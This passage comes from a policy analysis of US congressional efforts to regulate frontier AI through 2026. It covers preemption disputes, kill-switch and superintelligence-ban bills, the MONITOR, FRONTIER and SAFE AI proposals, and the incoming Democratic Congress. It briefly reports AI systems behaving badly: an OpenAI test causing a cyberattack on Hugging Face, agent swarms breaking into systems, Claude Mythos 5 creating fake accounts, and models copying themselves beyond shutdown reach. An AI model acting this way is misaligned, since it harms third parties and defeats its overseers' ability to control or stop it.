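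Supporters of preemption see the state laws as the problem. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* that a federal framework would help only if it replaced the "regulatory patchwork" with a single rule. A developer that must satisfy several states may spend more on paperwork without making its model any safer. But a weak national rule would remove the states' protections and might leave little in their place, and Congress could take years to correct it.

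The dispute over preemption has also held up bills on other subjects. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* described partisan disagreement over preemption in two broad bills on children's online safety and privacy, while many narrower bills had support from both parties.

S. 2938 contains no clause overriding state laws, so preemption cannot be a direct objection to it. But the lack of such a clause may have hurt the bill's chances, because for many Republicans and companies the main appeal of a federal law was a single national rule.

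Of these causes, the leaders' control of the schedule has the strongest evidence, at least for 2026. Johnson and Barrasso indicated publicly that they did not expect votes, and bills that had already cleared committee went no further. Trump's opposition supported that decision. Preemption best explains why the bill's likely supporters did not unite behind an alternative to S. 2938. These causes do not explain 2023 and 2024, when the main obstacle was that senators had not yet written a bill.

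### The warnings of September 2026

If Congress had failed to act only because few members were worried, a sharp rise in concern should have led to a law, or at least a vote. Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 tested this. In July, an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to develop self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also expressed their fears publicly.

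*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei said on September 12 that the industry must slow down, and that Altman agreed the same day. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never seen an industry or a chief executive ask for regulation.

In a letter quoted by Solender, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had broken into public websites and systems, and said that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". They now had incidents to point to, but they were still asking for a testing programme that could not block a dangerous release.

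Two other proposals focused on shutting AI down. John Kennedy planned to introduce a bill on September 16 that would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's House bill would require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, July 23, 2026) appears to describe the same bill.

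The power to order a shutdown matters because a company may not want to use its own off switch. It would lose money and customers by turning off a popular model, and it might dispute that the model was dangerous. But a shutdown order works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the developer still controls every copy. An order would do little about a model that anyone can download, or one that had already copied itself to other computers.

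Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went much further on September 23. Their bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, as Roll Call reported. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it. The department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

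The ban on superintelligence sets a higher threshold than the definition in S. 2938, which a system could meet by matching human abilities. But Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Existing models may already meet part of that description, since Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts in July. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but a regulator who read the list literally could ban models that companies already sell.

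Steinhauser said the two sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he preferred "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A pause that bound only American companies might slow the most capable developers while leaving Chinese ones free to catch up. Ro Khanna, by then the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, called for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards.

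Klobuchar, Thune and Cruz had the best-placed bill, because Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz chaired the committee. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators might introduce it within a week. Five days later, Thune wondered aloud whether it would get "any traction". Hashim and colleagues did not include it among the three serious frontier AI bills they counted in December.

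Johnson told reporters that the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated and that companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to. He said a moratorium would make America lose its "edge to China". In suggesting that companies could slow down by themselves, he overlooked David Evan Harris's 2024 Senate testimony that a company acting alone loses customers to less careful rivals. Thom Tillis rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but also wanted the industry to start by regulating itself.

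On September 22, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. He treated superintelligence as something to win and dismissed the idea that it could take over the world. In 2024, the USCC's commissioners had given a similar reason for their AGI programme.

None of the September proposals appears to have received a floor vote by early December. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, had listed Congress's other unfinished work, including the budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner said Congress does nothing "until we have a holy heck moment". Solender noted that Congress had passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, chips and guns after the crises of 2020 and 2021. But President Biden wanted those laws, whereas Trump opposed new limits on AI.

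### The bills of late 2026

The proposals became more detailed after the election. Three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations for advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues considered two of these, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, to be the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills to date.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three and grew out of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte introduced the first version on July 23 as H.R. 9925, and Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described uniform national standards, with heavier duties for larger developers. Trahan has since revised the bill. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion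 draft. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican.

| | S. 2938 (2025) | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power to block release | Only if a developer does not take part | Yes | Yes; release needs approval | Yes |
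| Limits on automated AI research | None; requires testing and a report | None aimed directly at it | None aimed directly at it | Regulator can set limits |

The bills differ most in how far they rely on outside organisations for testing. Supporters of independent organisations argue that technology changes too fast for fixed rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such organisations, wanted a "competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases. Competition could attract experts whom the government could not afford to hire, but it could also reward the most lenient verifier if developers can choose who checks them. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for business, but an agency would have to recruit enough of them. Blumenthal had the same worry about a new regulator in 2023.

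The SAFE AI Act would require evaluators to test a model before a company used it internally as well as before release, which S. 2938 does not require. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, such as breaking into another company's computers.

The largest change from S. 2938 is a power to block releases. The MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model, much like the licences Altman proposed in 2023. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so an official who wanted to stop a model would have fewer criteria to judge it by. The SAFE AI Act would include both standards and a power to block. Its sponsors described that power more narrowly in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline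 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, quotes her on "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

The most unusual provision in the draft SAFE AI Act concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, make companies set limits on how quickly their models' abilities grow or on what goes into developing them. The center could also require a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". S. 2938, according to the text on Congress.wiki, instead asks the Energy Department to report on "automated AI development capabilities", along with self-replication and scheming.

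Limits on what goes into development would be easier to enforce than limits on the growth of a model's abilities. An inspector can count the chips that a company assigns to automated research, or check that a person approved each training run. There is no agreed unit for measuring growth in abilities, and a company might learn that it had broken a limit only after training the model. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the provision would in effect let the office ban fully automated AI research. They called the bill the first to address the problem directly, although Sanders and Casar had already proposed banning systems that can modify their own functions.

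Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of its rules would not begin until July 2028. The five-year period that Bengio found most worrying in 2023 will end that same month.

All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, which is a reversal for the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. His absence suggests that Republican support may be hard to keep without preemption. At least one Republican, Maloy, supports a bill without it and wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards.

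### What a Democratic Congress could change

Any of these bills that has not become law will expire on January 3, 2027. Democrats will take control of both chambers that day (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, which Cantwell would normally take over, and Hakeem Jeffries of New York is in line to replace Johnson as Speaker. Cruz and Johnson, who both stood in the way in 2026, will therefore no longer decide what gets a hearing or a vote.

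AI was an issue in the election and in the contest to lead Senate Democrats afterwards. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Because the question combined the two, some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland made AI regulation a key part of his campaign to replace Schumer (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers, and a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

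He was answering a letter from John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who thought the Senate was "acting too slowly". Hickenlooper asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement and setting up a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). In the House, Lieu and Bill Foster have pushed for a similar committee, and Jeffries is reportedly open to one. LaCasse noted that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might object. A select committee could hold more hearings, but unless it could also approve legislation, a bill like S. 2938 would still have to go through the Commerce Committee.

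Passing a bill in the Senate will remain difficult. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. Even then, they would need at least four Republicans to end debate on a bill. Trump will be president until January 2029, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans. Some Republicans might help. In December, Nathaniel Moran argued in Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast.

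Trump is more likely to sign a bill on superintelligence than his posts suggest, because his administration already reviews models and is demanding outside audits. He might accept a law that confirmed what his officials were already doing, especially if it left them in charge. But that law might put off Democrats who, like Trahan, want to keep AI safety out of "the national security apparatus".

Investigations will be easier, since committees can issue subpoenas without the president's approval. Committees could force AI companies to explain incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which Hawley had already begun to examine. Investigations could also crowd out legislation. In late November, Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which all three new bills would put in charge of AI safety.

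### Unconcerned or unable to act

The evidence from 2023 to 2025 mostly supports the view that Congress never took the danger seriously. Senators who heard warnings of extinction spent most of their time on other subjects, and S. 2938 gained only one more sponsor in its first year. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, asked whether Congress was asleep "as we hurtle towards AGI". He wrote that he had been hearing about the threat to humanity for years but was not sure all his colleagues had.

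The other reading, that members were worried but could not act, fits the autumn of 2026 better. By then, members of both parties had written bills on loss of control, and some had asked their leaders for votes. But Congress was still divided over the danger. Speaker Johnson thought the warnings were exaggerated, and he could keep such bills off the House floor. The worried minority could not act largely because the people who set the schedule were not worried enough, or were more worried about China.

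The new House will help show which of the two readings is right. From January, Democrats can pass a bill there without Republican votes. If they pass a strong frontier AI bill that then fails in the Senate or is vetoed, their concern will be hard to doubt. They will not be able to blame Johnson if they hold hearings for two years and never schedule a vote.
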